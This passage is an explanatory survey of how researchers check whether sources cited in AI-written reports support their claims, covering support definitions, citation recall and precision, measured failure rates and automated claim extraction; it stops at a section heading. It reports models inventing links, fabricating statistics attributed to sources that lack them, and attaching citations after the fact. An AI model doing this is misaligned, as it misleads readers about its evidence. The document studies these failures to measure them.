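# Checking whether cited sources support the claims in AI-written documents

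## What does it mean for a source to support a claim?

A citation links a statement to a source where readers can check the evidence. Scholars, lawyers and Wikipedia editors have long relied on citations, and AI systems now write heavily cited documents too. To produce a deep research report, an AI agent (a language model that can run its own searches) reads many sources and writes a long report that cites them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer systems that do this. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 360 such reports from nine systems, on tasks such as assessing Japan's market for elderly consumers. A single report can draw on hundreds of web pages, and few readers will open them all.

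A claim is a statement in a document that someone can check against evidence, usually one sentence or part of one. Its attribution is the link the document makes between the claim and its cited source. The source supports the claim when a careful reader would conclude that the claim is true according to the source. Whether a claim counts as supported can depend on how strictly one applies this definition.

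### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a writer claims that "Ellwick Bridge closed to all traffic in March 2021, after inspectors found cracks in its cables," and cites a notice on the county's website. The notice reads in full, "In March 2021 inspectors found cracks in two cables of Ellwick Bridge. On 1 June the county closed the bridge to lorries. Cars may still cross."

The citation has to pass four tests, in this order:

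1. The source exists. A language model can produce a plausible address for a notice that the county never published.
2. The link opens. The county may have published the notice and later rebuilt its website, so that the old address returns an error.
3. The page is on the topic. The link might open a list of swimming-pool hours.
4. The page supports the claim. The link opens the real notice, about the right bridge and the right cracks, and the sentence is still wrong by it: only lorries had to stay away, and only from June.

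*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, contains real cases from both ends of this list. One report dated the closing of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024 and cited the government's page on the case, where the timetable gives 3 November. Another gave the price of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys as $35 billion, which other sources confirm, and cited a page that has no trace in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. (The archive does not hold every page, so this is strong evidence of an invented address and a little short of proof.)

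Evaluators often merge some of the tests. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, score whether the link works, whether the content is relevant and whether the facts check out. They give a link score of zero to a page that never existed, has moved or is behind a paywall, even though a paywalled page may support the claim. Most of the failures they found in 14 models were on the fact check, which is also the hardest test to run because it requires reading the page.

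Lawyers have reason to divide that last test further. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) first check whether a report describes a legal authority faithfully, including its conditions and exceptions (fidelity), and then whether the authority supports the specific point the report cites it for (applicability). A report can summarise a statute correctly but draw a broader conclusion from it than the statute allows. They multiply a citation's scores for existence, fidelity and applicability, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

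### The "according to" test

Much later work uses the definition of support from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a Google Research paper that calls its standard Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Under AIS, a sentence *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", with *s* interpreted as of a stated time. The time matters because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true on some dates and false on others.

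The sentence also has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who and when, so the standard applies to a full paraphrase, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." A source can support a claim that takes some arithmetic to confirm. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release (November 1968) supports this one, even though it never states his age. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether a sentence was understandable before they saw the source, because readers who have seen the source tend to fill in what the sentence leaves out. The annotators then had to reject misleading wording, missing context and even slightly altered details, and one unsupported part failed the whole text.

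Whether a source supports a claim can depend on how much outside knowledge the reader may use. Suppose a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case. Recent instructions for language models that judge citations are worded more strictly. *Dr.Credit* (2026) accepts an equivalent paraphrase and rejects topic overlap or a merely plausible inference, while *InsightRAG* (2026) forbids any appeal to outside knowledge. I doubt that either wording would get two careful people to agree on the trilogy example.

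### Grades of support

A yes-or-no verdict hides differences in how well a source supports a claim, so many evaluators use grades instead. Four grades cover most current schemes. The examples all cite the county's notice.

| Grade | What the source contains | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Everything the claim asserts | Inspectors found cracks in two cables of Ellwick Bridge in 2021. |
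| Partly supported | Some of it, or a weaker version | Inspectors found cracks in two cables in 2021, for the third time in a decade. |
| Contradicted | Something incompatible with it | In June 2021 the county closed the bridge to cars. |
| Not enough material | Nothing that settles it either way | The repairs cost £4 million. |

*Peerify* (2026), which checks peer reviewers' comments against the manuscripts they reviewed, uses four similar labels. If a reviewer writes that a method beats all its rivals, but the manuscript shows it beating only most of them, the comment is labelled "partially supported".

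The grades don't suit claims that are partly right and partly wrong. The sentence about the bridge closing to all traffic is right about the cracks but wrong about the closure. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) and *Dr.Credit* both count a claim as partially supported whether the source omits the rest of it or contradicts it. Under that definition the bridge sentence is partially supported, which understates the error because its main point is false.

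The support rate also depends on how a method counts partial support. Suppose a report makes ten claims, and its sources fully support six, partly support two, contradict one and don't address one. The support rate is 60% under the AIS rule. *InsightRAG* would give 80%, because it adds full and partial support together when it reports a single rate. It also gives the same label to claims the source contradicts and claims the source doesn't address, so its results don't distinguish between the two.

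### Supported, true, and actually used

Whether a source supports a claim depends only on what the two texts say. If the county's clerk had mistyped the month, the notice would still support a report that repeated the mistake. The Synopsys claim was true but had no source to support it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality to separate measures.

A third property is whether the writer used the source at all. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) study this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, for systems that retrieve documents and have a language model answer from them. They call support correctness, and they call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a system answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. A reader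 can't tell from the text whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from its training and then attached a document that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization.

To look for the second case, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for cited answers, pasted them into other passages, and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, and 57% of the time when the model had rated it relevant but had not cited it. The abstract says that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. This claim is too broad, because the figure comes from one model under one condition, and only from answers in which the original phrase reappeared.

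Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control run without the planted words. In one case the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead. The model switched citations like this for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia and for 3% on a set answered from other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan concede that even in these cases the model may just be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the cited passage now contains the planted words.

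A source can support a claim even if the system did not use the source to write it. This matters little to a reader deciding whether to believe one sentence, but it matters to someone who checks twenty citations, finds them good, and concludes that the system reads what it cites. An outsider with only the two texts can test whether the source supports the claim, but not whether the system used it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the answer to that second question in the model's internal components.

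### Citation recall and citation precision

Two scores summarise support over a whole document. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to supporting their claim. A document needs both because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a writer who cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

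*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) put the scores in a form a program can compute. The function φ(*P*, *s*) equals 1 if passage *P* supports sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. *C* is all the passages cited for *s*, joined together.

- The recall of *s* is 1 if *s* has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. Citation recall is the average over sentences.
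- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In words, *c* does not support the sentence alone, and the other citations manage without it.
- The precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has recall 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. Citation precision is the average over citations.

Suppose source A is the county's notice and source B is a local history page that gives only the year the bridge opened, 1931. A three-sentence paragraph with four citations then scores as follows.

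| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellwick Bridge opened in 1931, and in March 2021 inspectors found cracks in two of its cables. | A, B | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| The county closed it to lorries in June. | A | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| The repairs cost £4 million. | B | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/4, or 75%.

Sources A and B support the first sentence only when taken together, so a method that scores each pair of sentence and source separately, as Onweller and colleagues' does, could record two failures for a sentence with nothing wrong in it. The formula avoids this because removing either source leaves the sentence without full support. But if the sentence also cites source C, a newspaper story that also reports the cracks, the formula counts A as irrelevant because B and C suffice, and C as irrelevant because A and B suffice.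 Adding a good source thus lowers the paragraph's precision from 75% to 2/5, or 40%.

Liu and colleagues' rule handles the case better. It counts a partly supporting citation when the sources together support the sentence but none does so alone, which gives 4/5, or 80%, for the same five citations. Gao and colleagues knew their rule had this flaw but kept the rule because no model they tried in 2023 could reliably recognise partial support.

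One solution is to split sentences into smaller claims, so that the opening date and the cracks are judged separately. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this to detect partial support, and *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) computes recall and precision on these smaller claims. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, however, because the same metric name can refer to different formulas. *WebCiteS* defines "citation recall" as the share of all available supporting documents that the writer cited. If A, B and C are the available supporting documents and the writer cites only A and B, the first sentence scores 2/3 by this formula and 1 by Gao and colleagues'.

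Researchers also disagree about which sentences to count. Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the world, including "The Pope is Catholic". *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) leaves out sentences that repeat the user's question or follow from earlier sentences, which made up about a tenth of those its annotators examined. Xu, Qi and colleagues also object to scoring citations by support alone, because a physics textbook would be a better citation for a statement about inertia than a science-fiction script, even if the script supports it. Their annotators rate citations from 1 to 5 and may mark down a weak source.

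### Checkers, reviewers and their errors

A checker is an automated system that decides whether evidence supports a claim, as φ does in the formulas. A reviewer is a person who checks claims against evidence. Both make two kinds of error. A miss is an unsupported claim that the checker or reviewer accepts, such as the £4 million for repairs. A false alarm is a supported claim that they reject, such as the closure to lorries in June.

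The two errors need to be counted separately. If 90 claims in a hundred are supported, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but misses every unsupported claim. What counts as an error also depends on how support is graded. Accepting the claim about cracks "for the third time in a decade" is a miss under the AIS rule, but it is correct if partial support counts as support.

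## How often do citations in AI-written documents fail?

Links in AI-written reports now usually work and lead to pages on the topic, but those pages support the claims much less reliably. Published estimates of how often a citation fails to support its claim range from under 10% to over 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between systems, and a good deal comes from what the evaluators chose to count.

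### Invented sources

The best-known failures involve sources that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists this case alongside a different kind of failure, in which the search service Perplexity attributed made-up reviews to named doctors. Cases like *Mata* probably get more attention because they are easy to prove, since anyone can look up a court case and find that it doesn't exist.

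Rao and colleagues tested the links that ten models gave in answer to 100 research questions, then searched for the dead ones in the Wayback Machine to estimate how many were invented. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of all links did not open, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy, which they took as a sign of invention. They call these figures lower bounds, but their method also counts real pages that the archive never visited as invented, which raises the figures.

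The deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 13.3% of its 11,309 links apparently invented. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that run a single search (10.7% against 4.8%). But their comparison includes only two deep research agents, and nearly three quarters of those agents' links came from Gemini. The other agent, OpenAI's, invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models.

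Dead links are also easy to fix. When the same researchers gave GPT-5.1 a tool to test its own links, the share of confirmed dead links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also ended below 1%. Between 10% and 20% of the links stayed unclassified, mostly because websites block automated visitors or charge for access.

Models that search before they write seldom invent whole references. *BizSage* (2026), which describes a system for business research, reports no invented references among the system's 894 citations and only a handful in the output of two rival agents. It cites earlier studies that put the rate of invented references at 14% to 95% for language models working alone. That problem persists, according to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). The *BizSage* audit also found that about 40%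 of one rival's valid citations came from unrelated fields, an error that no test for invented references would catch.

### Real papers, wrong claims

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured both problems on the same citations. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, tried to answer unsolved biomedical questions using ten research databases. When asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one model reported that efficacy against COVID-19 had stayed at about 91% and cited a paper by its PubMed number. The figure was roughly right and the text named the correct trial, but the PubMed number belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

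Of the 4,863 citations, 0.7% led to no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times higher because it treated papers as missing when a busy database temporarily refused requests. A judge model (a general language model prompted to act as a checker) then compared each real paper's title and abstract with the claim and classified 15.9% of these papers as not supporting it.

Jeong calls these "wrong-paper" citations, which is a little misleading because the category includes papers on the right subject that don't support the specific claim. The figure also depends on the method. With a second judge model, it was 10.6%. Weighting the three tested models equally raises it to about 30%, because DeepSeek-V4 supplied most of the citations, and equal weighting gives more influence to GLM-5.1, the weakest model, which failed on 57% of its 97 citations.

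Partial support matters more than either of these. The abstract fully supported the claim for only 37.4% of citations and partly supported it for 46.7%. (The paper's text gives 28.1% for partial support, but the three shares add up to 100% only with 46.7%.) Under the strict AIS rule from the previous section, the failure rate would be 63% instead of 16%. Judging from abstracts probably inflates the share of partial support, since many cited details appear only in the body of a paper.

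### Fourteen models and three tests

Onweller and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of models. Each model searched the web and wrote a cited report on each question. A program then split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to citations and fetched the cited pages. Judge models scored whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows the share of citations that passed each test.

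| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
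| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but factual support ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) did worse overall, producing a usable cited report for 17% to 40% of questions. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

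In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how much research two of the models could do by capping their tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search) at seven levels from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
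| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% at every level. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, where a model that has gathered more material is more likely to confuse which fact came from which page. Their abstract reports an average drop of "approximately 42%", which is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6.

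### How far to trust those figures

Several choices in the method probably make the support scores too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a paragraph opens with two sentences about the history of Ellwick Bridge, then reports the cracks and cites the county's notice. The program records three claims citing the notice, and the first two fail, although the writer may have meant to cite it only for the third.

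The judge also gives a zero when the page contradicts the claim, when the page doesn't mention it, and when the judge is uncertain. It fails sources that support a sentence only in combination, too. It does accept facts that are merely "consistent" with the page, which slightly offsets this strictness.

The judge may not have seen the whole page. For the topic test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They don't mention cutting pages for the fact test, but their pseudocode passes the same stored text to both tests. If the cut applied to both, a claim whose support appears only after the first 5,000 characters would count as a failure.

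The judges also make mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight judge models had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 on factual support, where a perfect score is 1.

Another weakness of the depth experiment is its small size. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations at each level, but the percentages limit the possible counts. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two tool calls fits 11 citations out of 14, and Claude Opus 4.6's 80.0% fits 4 out of 5, though multiples such as 22 out of 28 would also fit. If 11 out of 14 is right, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's figure runs from about 52% to 92%. At the other end, 16.7% fits 20 out of 120, a larger sample, but a single report contains many citations, so those 120 could come from only a few reports.

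GPT-5.4 accounted for 2,159 link tests in the main comparison. The paper describes 130 questions, but no whole number of successes out of 130 gives the 83.3% success rate it reports for Claude Haiku 4.5. All of its success rates fit 30 questions. If there were 30 reports, GPT-5.4 would average about 72 citations in each, so the figure for 150 tool calls could come from one or two reports.

Some decline with depth is still believable, because both models show it and Claude Opus 4.6 declines fairly steadily. But GPT-5.4's fall depends heavily on the two ends of the table. Between 10 and 100 tool calls, it drops only from 46% to 37%. The rule about uncited sentences might also explain part of the drop, if deeper research leads to longer reports with more uncited sentences before each citation. The fall from 79% to 17% is therefore a poor guide to how deep research affects citations in general.

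### A second audit with a similar range

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) tested public products through their websites in August 2025, using 303 questions. Some questions were on contested issues, and others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A judge model compared every statement in an answer with the full text of every source the answer listed. The paper defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

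GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79.1%, You.com's 72.3%, Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode 62.1% and Perplexity's deep research mode 58.0%. Gemini's scored 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. The abstract gives a range of 40–80%, which leaves out GPT-5's ordinary web search, at 31.4%.

This range almost matches the 39–77% of Onweller and colleagues, but the two studies used different methods. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of links whose pages they could not read, which removes some failures, and they counted each citation only toward the statement it was attached to. Equally good systems should score higher under the more forgiving method, so perhaps the products of 2025 were worse or the similarity is a coincidence.

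Some of the other figures in the audit are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per answer. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those citations supported their statements. Yet in the same table, 97.5% of the statements relevant to the question had no support from any listed source. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

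### Where the errors enter

A deep research system is usually a chain of agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. They compared each agent's output with the input it had received. If a sentence in the report lacked support, they worked backwards until they found the agent whose output did not match its input.

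Citation recall in the finished reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the searcher's extracts from single pages were wrong, compared with 70.8% of sampled sentences from the researcher, which merges several sources into notes, and 30.9% of those from the orchestrator.

Even so, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. An agent's bad output does no harm if the report never uses it, whereas everything the orchestrator writes can reach the reader. In about 70% of the orchestrator's errors, the content was in its notes but the reader could not trace it, because the orchestrator left out a citation, gave too few, or relied on a note that had no source. In the other 30%, it wrote something that its notes did not support.

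MS-Agent's errors were also mostly about citations, and its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported content, often a precise made-up statistic attributed to a source that doesn't contain it. Low citation recall can therefore mean either that a system failed to cite its sources properly or that it invented facts, and the second is much worse for a reader who relies on the report.

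Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, make a similar distinction. They call a claim misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another page that the agent retrieved does, and fabricated if no retrieved page does. Citing the right page would fix a misattributed claim. Across six research agents, 10% to 15% of claims were fabricated and 7% to 21% were misattributed. OpenAI's agent fabricated claims about twice as often as it misattributed them, and Salesforce's did the reverse. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues picked questions on which two other agents had already made errors.

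Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes for AI-Q in separate trials. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the original pages. Each change raised citation recall from about 65% to about 70% on 50 questions, but each figure had a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be chance. The extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, a more convincing gain. The tracing method's classification of the type of error matched the human classification only 76% of the time on 50 sentences.

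### Newer models

Most of these figures describe models that their makers have since replaced. Three studies from late 2026 cover newer models, but only one reports how often cited sources support the claims.

*DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on start-ups seeking investment. The paper's main evaluation uses GPT-6 Luna. Two analysts at the investment firm separately checked the sources for all 240 cited claims in 20 reports, and agreed on 92.9% before discussing the rest. After the discussion, they rated 84.2% of the claims as fully supported and 93.3% as at least partly supported. Ten claims had no support, which leaves six whose sources the analysts couldn't open.

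Most of the studies above found less support and relied on judge models, whereas people read the sources in this study. The task was also easier. DealsFlow runs a fixed set of at most ten web searches, numbers the results and gives them to the model before it writes, and each report has about a dozen cited claims. A deep research agent chooses its own searches and may cite a hundred pages. The reviewers were insiders who worked with the system, and one of the authors settled the disputes they could not resolve. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, usually to tone down an overstated claim or remove an unsupported one.

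*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on the full text of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. Two of the tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the third was Google's NotebookLM. All three correctly identified the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing in the same group. A writer who makes that mistake will cite an article for more than it contains. Two experts who did not know which tool had written each summary of the literature still found the summaries largely accurate, though short on insight.

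*CompareDR* (Wu and colleagues) scored reports from GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and other recent models on "evidence", which combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims. GPT-6 in ChatGPT's deep research mode scored 86 out of 100, Claude Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores are grades, not percentages of citations that support their claims. The automated scores agreed with human readers in 59% of comparisons on evidence, the lowest agreement for any quality scored. Even so, the large gaps between systems suggest that support still varies widely among current products.

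### How often do people get it wrong?

Human authors misreport their sources too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in medical publications. They count any claim that an author attributes to a source as a quotation, even in paraphrase. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. For example, one paper made a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a typical minor error, a paper reported "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as "42 patients".

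The rate did not improve over the period covered, from 1984 to 2022, and it varied widely between studies. The expected range for a new study of the same kind is 5% to 46%. Part of the variation comes from how researchers count. Some of the original studies reported the number of references checked but not the number of quotations, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations for 22 of them. Those 22 studies had an average rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest.

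The 16.9% figure for the medical literature is not directly comparable to the AI figures, such as the 15.8% of DealsFlow's claims that lacked full support. Studies of human-written papers count some things as errors that the AI studies do not. If an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from an earlier paper, many of these studies mark the citation as wrong even when the review states the finding correctly. An AI system that did this would normally get full credit.

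The AI studies are stricter in other ways. Hirsch and colleagues count a missing citation as a failure when a claim should have had one, which none of the human studies did. Most of the medical quotations also come from peer-reviewed, edited journal articles, while the AI reports are first drafts on topics ranging from consumer markets to theology. Human raters judged the medical quotations, while judge models assessed most of the AI citations.

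A fair comparison would have the same reviewers apply the same rules to human and AI documents on the same topics. Until someone reports one, the human figures mainly show that a failure rate of zero is the wrong benchmark. A system whose citations fail half the time would still be bad, even compared with the highest failure rates found in human studies.

### How the count changes the answer

The unit counted, the strictness of the test and the field can each change the failure rate severalfold. The effect of field is the hardest to isolate because it depends on the system. Jeong's biomedical agents almost never invented a reference, and Jeong contrasts them with *ResearchMath*, a study of AI writing in mathematics that found about 54% of references were fake. But in tests by Rao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far more dead links in medicine than in mathematics. One likely reason is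 that Jeong's agents searched databases in which every paper has a permanent number, while Claude cited the open web.

Every figure in this table is a failure rate, and each row compares two results from the same study.

| What changes | Study | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hirsch and colleagues, AI-Q on 50 questions | 12% of citations | 36% of claims |
| Unit | Tang and Carson | 16% of claims not fully supported | 70% of reports needing a correction |
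| Strictness | Jeong | 16% with no support | 63% without full support |
| Strictness | Tang and Carson | 7% without even partial support | 16% without full support |
| Strictness | Baethge and Jergas, human authors | 8% seriously wrong | 17% wrong in any way |
| Field | Rao and colleagues, three models | 5% dead links in business | 11% dead links in theology |
| Field | Rao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% dead links in mathematics | 17% dead links in medicine |

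## How does an automated checker work, step by step?

Judge models produced most of the failure rates in the previous section, but judging is only one step. Before judging, a checker has to find the claims in a report, match each claim to its source, fetch the pages and choose which passages to test. A mistake at any step can raise or lower the final score.

Suppose a report on a county's bridges has just introduced Ellwick Bridge. The next sentence has two citations, marked here as A and B:

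> It opened in 1931 (B), and in June 2021 the county closed it to lorries because inspectors had found cracks in two of its cables (A).

Source A, the county's notice, reports the cracks and the closure to lorries but gives no reason for the closure. Source B, the local history page, gives only the opening year. A careful reader of both would probably accept the sentence, with some hesitation over "because".

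### Finding the claims

Many checkers start by splitting sentences into small claims. For example, a sentence about a bridge might contain at least three: the bridge opened in 1931, the county closed it to lorries in June 2021, and inspectors found cracks in two of its cables. FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring AI-written biographies, splits text into very small claims. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), which describes a small model for checking claims, FActScore's biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 claims each, or about one for every four words.

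There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into smaller claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) show in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could be divided until one of the claims is "California exists". Trivial claims like this almost always pass, so they raise the support rate.

Later methods try to skip claims that aren't worth checking. *VeriScore* (2024) criticises FActScore for extracting everything, including unverifiable statements. SAFE, which adapts FActScore to other topics, adds a step that removes irrelevant claims, but this step also removes some checkable ones. VeriScore instead prompts a model to extract only verifiable claims.

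Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, has three stages. A language model first selects the sentences with verifiable content and cuts out the rest. It then looks for ambiguity, and finally splits what remains into claims. If a sentence has two plausible readings and the context doesn't show which is right, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. One of their examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or only one field at each.

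They compared these methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for the splitting. SAFE extracted claims from more than 93% of the sentences in which human annotators had found none. VeriScore did so for only 2%, but it captured just 56% of the checkable details, against 87% for SAFE and 88% for Claimify. (Claimify's developers designed this test, and GPT-4o also graded the details.)

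The checker can't mark a claim as unsupported if it never extracts that claim. If the omitted claims are typical of the report, the score stays about the same. But vague and complicated sentences are probably harder to support than simple ones, so a checker that skips them will tend to make a report look better supported than it is.

### What splitting loses

The three small claims from the Ellwick sentence leave out the word "because", so the checker never tests whether the cracks were the reason for the closure. The two pages support all three claims, so the sentence would pass even if the county had closed the bridge to lorries for some other reason.

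Dropping a qualifier can also cause a false alarm. If the second claim became "the county closed the bridge in June 2021", a checker could reasonably reject it, because the notice lets cars cross. *FacTool* (2023), another early checker, makes such cuts more likely because its prompt specifies claims of fewer than 15 words. The sentence "The county closed Ellwick Bridge to lorries in June 2021 because inspectors found cracks in two cables" has 17 words.

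Some systems avoid the problem by judging whole sentences. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does this in its tests of deep research reports so that errors in splitting don't affect the verdicts. Some evidence also suggests that splitting does little to improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting sentences into their component facts, usually two to four, raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and lowered that of the paper's own best model by 1.4. It adds that splitting may still be necessary when a checker has to search for its evidence.

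Whole-sentence checking has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a small error in a sentence that is mostly right. DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, accepted a sentence that correctly named the question sets used to test a research agent but described them all as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires combining several facts. Most questions in one of the sets, Natural Questions, need only a single fact. Checking the claim about Natural Questions separately would have made this error easier to catch.

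### Making each claim understandable out of context

A checker can't test the claim "It opened in 1931" unless the claim names what opened. FActScore left such pronouns in place. For example, it extracted "His notable film credits include *The Game*" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Most later methods give a language model the surrounding text and ask it to fill in the missing names. If the model fills in the wrong name, the checker will test a claim that the report never made.

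Pronouns are easier to fix than missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare or AI and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was only about the podcast.

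To measure how often missing context matters, they had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. They then searched the web separately for each version and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. For every combination of method and engine, more claims passed only in the short version than only in the full one, so missing context raised the score slightly. Some verdicts may have changed only because the two searches returned different pages.

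Context matters less when the checker already has the cited page, because the page usually makes clear who or what the claim is about. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to rewrite sentences from seven datasets so that they could stand alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but did not make any of the checkers tested more accurate.

### Matching claims to citations

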